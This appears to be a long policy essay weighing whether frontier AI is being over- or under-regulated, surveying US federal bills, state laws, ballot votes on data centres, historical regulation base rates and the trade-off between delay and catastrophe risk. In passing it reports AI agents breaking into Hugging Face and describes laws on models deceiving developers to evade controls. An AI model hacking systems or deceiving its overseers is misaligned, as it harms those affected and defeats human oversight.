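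Another commenter proposed, as a test, looking at governments that had heard little about extinction. China had regulated deepfakes and recommendation algorithms in 2022. In 2023 it required developers of generative AI to assess their training data and attack their own models to find faults. The European Union had drafted its AI Act before worries about extinction spread. So governments were keen to regulate AI without any help from effective altruists. But the Chinese standard did not focus on catastrophic risks, while key parts of Biden's order clearly reflected the concerns of people who feared extinction. Without those people, the commenter thought, the order would have looked more like the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, an earlier White House document about matters such as privacy and discrimination. On this account, advocacy had changed the content of the rules much more than their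 number. Barnett said he drew the same lesson.

A third commenter noticed that his forecast is limited as evidence because it assumes effective altruists will keep intervening. If the United States adopts a rule on deception in 2030, that will fit Barnett's forecast whether or not the advocates caused it. Barnett replied that predicting a world without their intervention had little value, since they will almost certainly intervene. This is a fair answer for one more person deciding whether to join the campaign, but it gives the movement as a whole no reason to think it could stop.

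Others doubted that the rules would work. One commenter argued that nobody yet had the tools to catch the most dangerous kinds of deception, and that regulation is imprecise, so a law might fit Barnett's description and still miss the danger. Another found the moves of 2023 only slightly encouraging, because almost nothing short of a complete halt would have reduced their alarm.

Another complaint was that Barnett had drawn his conclusion too early, since the trend might slow or reverse. He answered that his claim was about the longer trajectory. Three more years of politics make it possible to check that claim.

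### Washington since 2023

Biden's order, the first item on Barnett's list, required the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests and security measures to the government. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. One of Barnett's commenters had given a 40 percent chance that respected safety researchers would be calling the order a disappointment by late 2025, but it was no longer in force by then.

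A 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The vote shows that almost no senator would defend the ban in public, but not that 99 senators wanted strict rules. A senator could have voted to protect states' rights or a child-safety law back home and still wanted nothing done about frontier models.

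The White House and its allies kept looking for other ways to pre-empt state AI laws, that is, to override them with federal law. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating new pre-emption language in November. On 11 December Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute.

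Pressure from Washington still had some effect. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that HB 286 was "unfixable". The bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts that the bill, which had a Republican author, cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act of 2024, and the state replaced the act with a milder law, based on giving people notice, before any court had ruled.

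Something like Hobbhahn's story came true in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 30 September, the Senate held a hearing on rogue AI. Hobbhahn, who by then ran Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, testified. According to one viewer's account, relayed by Mowshowitz, every senator thought that Congress needed harsher liability and new legislation quickly. One of them asked whether to make it illegal for AI systems to build their own successors. But the hearing closed without agreement on next steps, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

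The proposals ranged from guidelines to a permanent ban. The main ones appear below, as described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), and MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

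| Proposal and sponsors | What it would do | Latest reported step in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Require audits and risk assessments; let the commerce secretary suspend work that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced 23 July; Trahan was rewriting it in November |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Make developers keep a means of shutting systems down; let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies | Introduced 23 July |
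| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) | Make developers show that they take reasonable care; send in government auditors; perhaps let officials block a release, with an appeal to the courts | Talks stalled by 29 September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development for a time | Announced 3 September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | Have a federal standards agency write guidelines for finding and controlling AI agents | Announced 9 September |
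| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley, Murphy) | Make developers and operators liable when their agents hack | Announced in October |

The first four include powers to stop a model's development, use or release, so they are at least partly heavy rules. None had become law by early December, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. The Senate draft revises a bill that Thune and Klobuchar first introduced in November 2023, the month of Barnett's essay. By the end of September, its drafters were not sure they would even introduce a bipartisan version before the midterm elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

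On the day that report came out, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal said companies could choose to stop being morally bound.

The elections gave Democrats both chambers of Congress. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author has not signed on to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A new AI safety caucus in the House has more than two dozen members from both parties. But Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which suggests he would not sign a new AI law. If everybody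 votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, and Democrats will hold at least 259 and 56 seats.

### The states and Europe

Much of the AI law that American companies face comes from the states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants one national standard, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. In 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. The 2025 count covers AI bills of every kind, few of which deal with catastrophe.

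Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their methods for assessing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. That comes close to the subject of Barnett's forecast, but this reporting duty covers only deception that someone has noticed and doesn't require developers to look for it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires safety plans and incident reports.

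A developer can comply with both laws and still train whatever it likes, so none of this is heavy regulation in the sense relevant here. Independent auditing might eventually provide a check, and California legislators introduced two bills in 2025 to enable it. SB 813 proposed independent bodies to verify the safety of models, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors.

The European Union went further and started earlier. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, well before ChatGPT, and sorted uses of AI by risk, with the most duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Rules for the most capable general-purpose models came later in the drafting. In July 2026 an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, and added a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery. So even the most willing regulator has postponed some of its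 rules while AI has been growing more powerful, which fits poorly with Barnett's trajectory. The delay matters less for catastrophic risk, because it doesn't affect the duties on the most capable models.

### Wide support and modest salience

If politicians simply followed public opinion, the laws would probably be much stricter. At the start of October 2026, Mowshowitz passed on a claim that nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. The claim came from a post by the betting site Polymarket, which mentioned a new national poll but gave no pollster, question or sample, so the exact share deserves little trust. The pollster David Shor, also without giving wording or sample, said that 64 percent of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat" to humanity's survival. Someone who puts p(doom) at only 5 percent could easily agree with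 that.

Shor also reported on the salience of AI, meaning how much it matters to voters compared with other issues. Its salience had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year, but AI still ranked 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. A politician who defies the majority on an issue ranked that low may lose very few votes.

In 2023 one of Barnett's commenters offered a forecast about whether at least 10 percent of Americans would call AI the most important issue by 2028. Barnett did not think it would settle anything, since rules can be strict even when few people rank the subject first. He has a point, as aviation safety rules are strict though hardly anyone votes on them. But when voters pay little attention, organised groups have more influence over the details, and the AI industry is well organised.

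By November AI clearly mattered more to voters. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. AI could still rank in the middle of voters' concerns, because a voter can call many things a major factor. More voters cited government corruption, the cost of living, the Iran war and immigration enforcement, according to the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*. The question also combined AI with data centres, so a person angry about an electricity bill and a person afraid of extinction would have given the same answer.

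### Data centres

Voters also acted on data centres directly. The Center for AI Safety counts 45 ballot questions with complete results across ten states in November 2026, and voters took the restrictive side in 44 of them. Other tallies differ because people counted different things. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists 41 local measures, and voters chose new limits in 40. The one exception in both tallies was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for extra review before the city approved large industrial projects.

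In votes on local moratoriums, 77 percent of the 265,967 ballots counted by the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union favoured restriction, according to Slade, Stockton and colleagues in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*. That is only about 6,000 votes per measure, and the places were not typical. About half of the measures were in Ohio, and citizens rather than officials had started more than half, so questions tended to appear where opposition was already strong. Opposition does extend beyond those towns, though. In an August survey by the climate news site Heatmap, 75 percent of the public opposed data centre development in their own community, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

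Effective altruists had little to do with the movement against data centres. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of it to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led environmental groups fought pollution from an xAI facility. An organiser who knocked on doors in Florida found that people kept bringing up utility bills and data centres. Water, noise and farmland also mattered. One opposition group estimated that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1, but the companies lost almost everywhere.

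It is the clearest case of the default response that Barnett predicted. People disliked the effects of a new technology and restricted it, without anyone having to persuade them that AI might kill everybody.

The restrictions offer poor protection against catastrophe, though. The Center for AI Safety points out that developers can build in another state, or abroad if the whole country imposes a ban. Better algorithms can also make models more capable without more computing power, and dangerous systems may arrive before data centre capacity limits development. Many of the measures are also mild. Voters in Oxford County, Maine, approved a pause on data centre development of just 180 days, and a common limit in the Midwest applies only to sites that draw more than 25 megawatts. Such a limit would keep a giant training centre out of one county but have almost no effect on whether someone builds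 it. The libertarian Cato Institute, in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), mentions some measures that only require approval or settle zoning.

### Who caused which rules?

Barnett's argument from timing shows that the language models were probably necessary for the political response of 2023, but it doesn't show that they were sufficient. Two items on his own list came from campaigns. The Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter, and the Center for AI Safety organised the extinction statement. These groups had an audience because of the new models, but they also told that audience which dangers to fear.

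The evidence that effective altruists influenced these laws through donations is incomplete. Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 and Alex Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and both then ran for Congress. Hashim reports in *The AI midterms have already begun* that writers on LessWrong, a forum with many effective altruist readers, urged people to donate to them, and that many commenters said they were giving each man the $7,000 maximum. Bores raised $1.2 million on his first day. These donations came after both men had championed their bills, so they cannot explain why the bills exist, but they might well encourage other legislators to write similar ones. In 2026, even the industry's main political group, Leading the Future, cited its support for the RAISE Act in an interview with CNBC.

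Ideas are easier to trace than money in the federal bills. Mowshowitz reports that Greg Casar, who announced the superintelligence ban with Sanders, came to worry about extinction by reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When witnesses from AI safety organisations appeared before the Senate in September, the senators already used terms such as "misalignment". It is hard to believe that Trahan's rewrite would include audits of recursive self-improvement if nobody had spent years warning about it. Hawley's case for his bill was instead that a company should pay when its faulty product hurts people, as any other manufacturer must, and a senator can reach that conclusion from the Hugging Face break-in alone.

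The 99–1 vote falls somewhere in between. According to the Israeli news site Ynet, which drew on reporting by Politico, the attempted ban on state laws stirred up unprecedented opposition. The coalition that later formed included consumer advocates, antitrust groups and AI engineers who feared what they had built. It won support by turning an abstract fear of extinction into everyday concerns about jobs, children and data centres. Effective altruists were probably one of several groups in the coalition.

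Governments still regulated AI where effective altruists were mostly absent, dealing with deepfakes, hiring software, children's safety and the noise of cooling fans. Rules and bills more often mention catastrophic risk, incident reports and loss of control where effective altruists were active. This comparison fits the view that advocacy changes the aim of regulation, but it can't prove that view, because effective altruists deliberately choose neglected subjects and the most serious incidents happened just when their campaigns were loudest.

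Even the strictest limits on computing power that both parties' leaders in Congress support are aimed at China. The House leaders of both parties back new chip restrictions in the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, as well as remote access to them. Such a ban could slow Chinese laboratories considerably, but it would leave American ones free to train models of any size.

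### A strong response, badly aimed

Barnett was right that humanity would not ignore the arrival of powerful AI. The public did not forget about AI in the way Hobbhahn described, and Congress was clearly paying attention in September 2026.

The default response still looks weak when measured by enacted law on frontier models. Unless advocacy has backfired, governments would have been no stricter without it, so the rules in force in December 2026 are the most that would have come by default so far. In the United States, those rules are only transparency duties in a few states, with no federal statute and no general power to stop a dangerous training run. Barnett can reply that he was talking about the long run, and his deception forecast has eight years left. An official who wanted heavy rules would now find a willing public and several draft bills. But anyone who says society has already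 overregulated frontier AI is relying on a prediction, because very little regulation of it exists.

The response is strong but poorly targeted if we also count local votes, state legislation and polls. This supports Barnett's advice more than his case against advocacy, because turning public anger into an audit requirement or a security standard is also advocacy, and is often done publicly.

A strong but poorly aimed response could even produce a heavy rule by accident. Sanders has cited the local votes in calling for a national ban on data centres. The ban, motivated largely by water and electricity bills, would slow frontier AI in the United States, at least for a while. It would also come close to the "stupid regulations" that Barnett did not want effective altruists to promote.

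## Are new technologies usually regulated too heavily?

Barnett's expectation that governments will overregulate AI rests on what they did with earlier technologies. Few rules bind frontier developers today, but if societies have eventually overregulated most inventions, they may still do the same to AI. In the discussion of his 2023 essay, Barnett quoted an old remark in which even Yudkowsky agreed that history shows too much caution, because a few visible deaths from a lack of regulation have more influence than the many silent deaths that regulation causes. Yudkowsky still wants a worldwide halt, so he evidently thinks AI is an exception.

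### Politicians, companies and the long term

To explain why regulation goes wrong, Tabarrok describes a government as thousands of people who each pursue their own welfare under loose constraints. Politicians want to win the next election, so they neglect harms that occur later or abroad. They also protect small, well-organised groups, such as copyright holders and drivers' unions, at everyone else's expense.

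But Tabarrok's examples don't all support Barnett. Governments run up debts for future generations to pay, subsidise fossil fuels and avoid taxing carbon, and at least the last two are failures to restrain something harmful. Tabarrok expects governments to ignore extinction, the extreme case, because almost all of the harm falls outside any one country and after any official's term. Barnett finds it difficult to name a technology that society clearly underregulates, but on Tabarrok's account burning coal would be one. Tabarrok's theory implies that governments will make too many AI rules about royalties and too few about catastrophe.

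A LessWrong commenter called cousin_it asked why anyone who thinks governments are short-sighted would rely on companies, which care about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that companies take better account of the future, because the price of an asset reflects what it will earn. A farmer who is about to retire won't exhaust the soil in the final season, since that would lower the price of the farm, whereas a politician nearing a term limit has no such asset to sell. cousin_it objected that, by this reasoning, politicians would follow only their own interests and obey the highest bidder, which would make democracy pointless.

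The farmer takes care because carelessness would ruin the farmer's own property, but an AI company could also destroy what belongs to everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $1 trillion could add $50 billion to its value by releasing a system with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. The expected loss to its shareholders' investment is about $10 billion, so the release looks profitable in a calculation that ignores everyone else's lives. The managers would presumably prefer not to die, but then fear or conscience is restraining them rather than the asset price. Tabarrok accepts that companies' incentives are badly wrong in important ways, but he wants a reason to believe that governments can reliably improve them.

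Kokotajlo found the essay frustrating because it did not engage with the case for regulating extinction risk. The people it was aimed at, including Yudkowsky, already know how often regulation goes wrong. Kokotajlo asked what Tabarrok expected to happen if nobody regulated AGI. Much of their disagreement is about the burden of proof. Tabarrok wants regulation to reliably improve outcomes, but someone with a p(doom) of 80 percent may only need to believe that governments sometimes help.

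Some officials did care about extinction in 2024. Commenting on the EA Forum copy of Tabarrok's essay, David Mathers noted that Biden's commerce secretary had picked Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, for a senior post at the government's new AI safety institute. Oliver Sourbut, who worked at the British equivalent, wrote that his colleagues took misalignment seriously, but called this situation "contingent and precious". It proved contingent in the United States, where Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI nine months later.

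### Waiting for experience

The economist John Cochrane makes a different case, based on how little anyone can foresee. His central claim, as chandsooran summarises it in *Cochrane's Law*, is that governments should not regulate AI until people have experience of what it does and what it costs. An EA Forum member who shared Cochrane's essay there didn't know whether he was right, but thought it harmful to promote regulation without answering such criticism.

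Cochrane argues that nobody predicted the social effects of inventions from the printing press to the internet, so rules written in advance would have aimed at the wrong things. He adds that regulators lack the information they need, that industries capture them, and that rules about what AI may say could amount to censorship. He would rather rely on competition and the rule of law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, similarly criticises automatically responding to each new technology with new statutes and agencies.

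This is good advice for dangers that a society can survive and learn from. If AI floods an election with lies, legislators can write a better rule before the next one, but they can't do that after an extinction. Cochrane was mainly addressing fears about democracy and jobs. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* includes a passage in which he quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu, who worries about how disruptive inventions will affect social and civic institutions, as an example of the thinking he opposes. The law professor who reproduced the passage, a colleague of Cochrane's, said that he was somewhat more worried than Cochrane.

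If Cochrane is right that nobody can predict what a new technology will do, nobody can confidently predict that AI will be harmless either. His argument is also much weaker against a duty to report incidents than against licensing. Licensing requires officials to judge a model before anyone has used it, while incident reports help provide the experience that Cochrane wants to wait for. One forum member agreed that AI regulation would probably go badly, and for that reason preferred an international pause, which would require less technical competence from officials.

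### Drug approval

The best measurements of whether a regulator is too strict come from medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can err by approving a drug that doesn't work or by rejecting one that does. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market education group FEE, argues that the FDA fears the first error far more. Newspapers can name the people killed by a bad drug, but nobody blames the FDA for the "invisible graveyard" of people whom a rejected drug would have saved.

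By convention, a drug trial must be designed so that a useless drug has at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculated what that limit should be to minimize the expected harm to patients, given how bad their disease is. For pancreatic cancer the result was 23.9 to 27.8 percent, about ten times the usual figure, because dying patients lose little by trying a drug that fails. For prostate cancer it was 1.2 to 1.5 percent, so the usual standard is too lax.

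An earlier working paper of the same title, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), gives figures for 25 leading causes of death in the United States. Severity runs from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death), and the side effects of medical treatment score 0.07. These are five of the diseases.

| Disease | Severity | US cases | Best threshold | The usual 2.5 percent is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 23,000 | 27.9% | too strict |
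| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 78,000 | 16.6% | too strict |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 8.9 million | 3.3% | slightly too strict |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 23.7 million | 1.3% | too lax |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 3.7 million | 1.2% | too lax |

The table can support three different base rates, depending on how we count the errors. If we count diseases, the FDA's standard is too strict for 20 and too lax for five, so 80 percent of the errors are on the side of caution, which appears to support Barnett strongly. If we count cases, the FDA is usually too lax, because the five diseases include diabetes and chronic lung disease, which are very common, and together the five account for about 76 percent of all cases. If we also weight each case by severity, the two sides are nearly level, at about 53 percent too lax and 47 percent too strict.

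FEE replies that the errors on the lax side are much smaller. That is true for a single disease, since 2.5 is much closer to 1.2 than to 27.9, but the smaller errors affect far more people.

The calculation assumes that half of the drugs that reach a trial are effective. If fewer are, the best thresholds are stricter. The calculation also covers only one part of drug regulation, so someone could accept every number in it and still think that the FDA takes too long or demands trials that cost too much.

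The fixed threshold also has defenders. Kennedy-Shaffer (2017), in *When the Alpha is the Omega*, argues that it has been a useful tool and that people are wrong to dismiss it as arbitrary. It persists even in the FDA's January 2026 guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes with some disappointment that the first design method the guidance proposes is to calibrate the trial to the conventional error rate.

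### Nuclear power and modified crops

Critics of regulation often use American nuclear power as their example. The risk analyst John Graham argued in 2004 that precaution after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had led to an unofficial moratorium on new plants, which left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Regulators did write stricter fire protection rules after a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and they required better training and emergency planning after Three Mile Island.

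But the industry was already in trouble by then. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report, trace the decline to the early 1970s. By September 1974, utilities had delayed 57 of 191 planned or unfinished plants by a year or more. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. Expensive oil had depleted the utilities' funds, inflation had raised the cost of borrowing, and demand for electricity was growing far more slowly than forecast. Utilities cut back on coal plants too, but nuclear plants needed more capital and were affected more.

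So the fear that followed Three Mile Island can't have started the decline. Regulation could still be partly to blame, because safety rules can add to financial costs. A utility that has borrowed $1 billion at 10 percent pays about $100 million in interest for each year of delay, whether the cause is a late delivery or a new rule about pipes. Measuring how much of the cost came from regulation would require tracing design changes and delays to particular requirements, which Hansen and Tickner don't attempt.

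They argue that the caution was justified because the dangers were real, as Chernobyl and Fukushima showed. But rules can be too strict even when the danger is real. Whether they are depends a good deal on how likely accidents are. In 1975 an official study put the chance of an accident like Three Mile Island at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor per year. With 100 reactors, that is anywhere from one accident every two and a half years to one every 250 years, and the best level of regulation would be very different in the two cases.

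It is similarly hard to decide which risks of genetically modified crops to count. Europe's restrictions can easily seem needless to someone who considers only the health of the people who eat the crops, but may not to someone who also worries about wild plants or about farmers who depend on a few seed companies.

### Counting false alarms

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) examines 88 cases in which someone claimed that a government had acted against something harmless. The claim was correct in four. In about a third of the others the risk was real, and in another third scientists had not settled whether it was. The rest included scares that no government had acted on, such as the claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer.

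The four were saccharin, food irradiation, a maize disease called Southern corn leaf blight, and swine flu. The swine flu case began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new flu strain that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people were vaccinated and some died as a result.

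Ford's decision was wrong in hindsight but may have been reasonable at the time. The programme's budget was $135 million, while the flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented a loss of that size, it was worth the money at any probability of a pandemic above about 3.5 percent, ignoring inflation and the harm from the vaccine. A government that always acted on a 10 percent chance of disaster might be right to do so, even though it would raise nine false alarms for every real one.

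These counts don't show that overregulation is rare, because Hansen and colleagues asked only whether each risk existed. A law that cost a billion dollars to prevent one death would pass their test. The economist's complaint, like Barnett's, is that rules cost more than they are worth.

Hansen and Tickner also set a demanding standard of proof. They count a case as a false alarm only if scientists have at least "high confidence" that the risk was absent, which they define as 67 percent or more. They mention that the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had listed just one substance as probably not causing it. Few people will ever be able to show by this standard that a past scare was groundless.

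Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, thinks the study was an excellent idea but objects to its methods. He says it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and treated disputed statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria can label a risk real even if it doesn't exist, which would explain why the study found so few false alarms.

The study is stronger evidence against the lists than against Barnett's general claim. Hansen and colleagues took their cases largely from books written to expose needless scares. These should have been among the critics' best examples, but most of them were doubtful. When the European Environment Agency invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution for an earlier report, it received no suitable ones.

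Some alleged scares led to modest rules that worked well. In the late 1970s, American officials considered banning nitrites, which keep bacon free of botulism but can form cancer-causing compounds. They decided a ban would bring botulism back, so they instead ordered meat companies to use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the reaction that forms the compounds. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no detectable amounts of them.

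### Hazards that governments left alone

Governments have also often regulated harmful products too lightly or too late. American companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923, and doctors warned about it within two years, but the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021. In 1898, a British factory inspector reported that asbestos dust was harming workers, and Britain completed its ban in 1999. Large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer by 1950, but most governments took decades to do much about it.

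Barnett could accept all of this, because he asked for technologies that society clearly underregulates today, and rich countries now control all three. But the examples still matter to his argument, which is about how societies respond to a new technology. Regulators were far too lax about lead and asbestos for most of a century before they became strict. Looking only at today's rules would miss the period when the harm occurred. Bangladesh's successful action against lead in turmeric also suggests that some poorer countries still regulate lead too little.

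Invisible victims explain these failures too. A death from lung cancer thirty years after breathing asbestos is as hard to connect with a regulator's decision as a death for want of an unapproved drug. Regulators are probably more cautious about harm that would be quick, obvious and easy to blame on them than about harm that is slow and spread thinly over many people. Companies also work to hide some harms. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some of them recruited scientists and media experts to cast doubt on evidence of danger.

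Gain-of-function research, the example Greenblatt put to Barnett, is harder to judge because the feared disaster might happen only once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the field has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of releasing a pathogen that kills 10 million people. That is an average of 1,000 deaths a year, which would justify expensive safeguards. Yet the field would have a 99.5 percent chance of going fifty years without a release. Anyone who judged the rules by the safety record would probably think them needlessly strict until a release happened.

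### Strictness and aim in copyright law

Barnett's own example of a bad technology law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, is hard to count as overregulation. The act bans breaking digital locks and also governs when websites must remove material that a copyright owner complains about. American law allows "fair use", which lets people copy parts of a work for purposes such as criticism. Techdirt's *Reform The DMCA?* argues that the ban on breaking locks obstructs fair use and that the removal system lets people censor it.

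Security researchers need an exemption from this law, not a weaker law overall. A smaller penalty for breaking locks would help both researchers and pirates, while Congress could exempt researchers without being more lenient on pirates. So the act is too strict on research and criticism, and could at the same time be too lenient on piracy. Someone who counts it as another case of excessive regulation has noticed a real fault but would predict the wrong remedy. Legislators may be about to repeat the act's mistake with AI. *What Proponents of Digital Replica Laws Can Learn* (2025), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, presents the act as a warning to supporters of bills against AI imitations of real people.

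### Choosing a comparison for AI

The estimated share of new technologies that are regulated too heavily depends on what is counted. Nuclear power and drugs come to mind because people have argued about their regulation for decades. People rarely mention spreadsheets or video games, which most governments left largely alone. The estimate also depends on whether it counts rules or technologies, and whether it weights each technology by how much good or harm it does. The FDA figures show how much the answer can change.

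It is also unclear which technologies AI resembles. Yun (2024), in *The Folly of AI Regulation*, compares it to the early internet and recommends the same restraint, because a rule that fixes one harm can still leave people worse off if it slows innovation. Such restraint makes sense for products whose makers can correct a fault after release, but much less sense for a model that has been stolen or has escaped its developer's control.

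Medicine is also a poor match for AI because its risks are easier to identify. In *Regulating AI*, an interview published by the American Enterprise Institute, Bronwyn Howell observes that with a new drug it is fairly obvious who might be harmed (the people who take it), and earlier testing gives some idea of a safe dose. Nobody has equivalent knowledge about AI. Her point is a reason not to copy the FDA, but it gives no reason to think the danger is small.

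People who fear extinction compare AI to dangerous pathogens, which can spread on their own and cause irreversible harm. The case for advocacy depends heavily on which comparison is used. Suppose governments are too strict with 80 percent of ordinary technologies but with only 30 percent of those that could cause a global disaster. Someone who thinks AI is equally likely to belong to either group should put the chance of excessive strictness at 55 percent. By the formula given earlier, extra strictness is then worthwhile if the possible gain is more than about 1.2 times the possible loss. If AI belonged to the ordinary group, the gain would have to be more than 4 times the loss.

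AI may not belong wholly to one group. Software that sorts job applications resembles other office software, while training a model that could design a virus resembles the work of a high-security laboratory. Peter Salib, a law professor, says he is sceptical of AI regulation in general but wants targeted rules against catastrophe. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, Salib (2025) is puzzled by writers who say they share this view but then oppose each bill that would create such rules.

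Barnett said he saw no strong reason why AI would depart from the usual pattern. International rivalry is one possible reason. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that since 2022 many policymakers have come to see safety oversight as a handicap in a race against other powers, and have been dismantling it. This fits well with Tabarrok's view of government, since he expects officials to favour whatever strengthens their armed forces. Nuclear weapons, Tabarrok's own example, are a closer parallel to AI than saccharin is, because few governments have feared that a rival would overtake them in saccharin.

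*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments avoid overregulating AI now while building the capacity to regulate it competently if the need becomes clear. This would suit someone who takes both Barnett's history and the risk of catastrophe seriously, but it assumes that the warning will come early enough. In 1976, one of the government's vaccine advisers suggested making the swine flu vaccine but storing it until signs of an epidemic were clearer. The head of the programme thought that distribution would take too long. In the 1957 pandemic, doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks began.

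## How much delay is worth how much safety

People who agree about how dangerous AI is and how well a rule would work can still disagree about whether the rule is too strict, because delaying AI also delays any benefits it would bring, and people value that loss very differently. Barnett and Kokotajlo tried to put numbers on it in April 2024, in the discussion of Tabarrok's essay.

### The cost of one year

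If advanced AI saves as many lives as Barnett hopes, rules that delay it will cause the early deaths of people alive now, including his friends and family. He thought others often neglected this harm because caring about it looked selfishly partial. He answered that partiality is morally permissible, and that he had no strong urge to sacrifice everyone he loved for a slightly better chance of preserving the species.

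He measured the harm of delay by the death rate. Before the pandemic, about 0.7 percent of the world's population died each year, or about 56 million of eight billion people. If AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a one-year pause would have to cut p(doom) by more than 0.7 percentage points to save more people than it loses. Kokotajlo agreed that this was the right threshold for someone who mainly wants to help people now alive.

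The same calculation works for longer delays (the figures here and in the table are illustrations, not Barnett's). At a death rate of 0.7 percent a year, 1 − 0.993¹⁰, or about 6.8 percent, of the people now alive would die during a ten-year delay. For someone with a p(doom) of 10 percent, the delay would therefore have to remove about two-thirds of the risk to be worthwhile. For someone with a p(doom) of 5 percent, no ten-year delay could be worthwhile, because the whole risk is smaller than 6.8 percent.

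Some of the people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway, so counting every death during the delay slightly overstates the case against waiting. If *p* is the risk of catastrophe without a delay, *p′* the risk after it and *m* the share of people who die during the delay, waiting saves lives on balance when (1 − *m*)(1 − *p′*) is greater than 1 − *p*.

| p(doom) without delay | Cut needed to justify one year | Cut needed to justify ten years | Share of the risk that ten years must remove |
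|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.67 points | 6.9 points | more than all of it |
| 10% | 0.63 points | 6.5 points | 65% |
| 20% | 0.56 points | 5.8 points | 29% |
| 50% | 0.35 points | 3.6 points | 7% |
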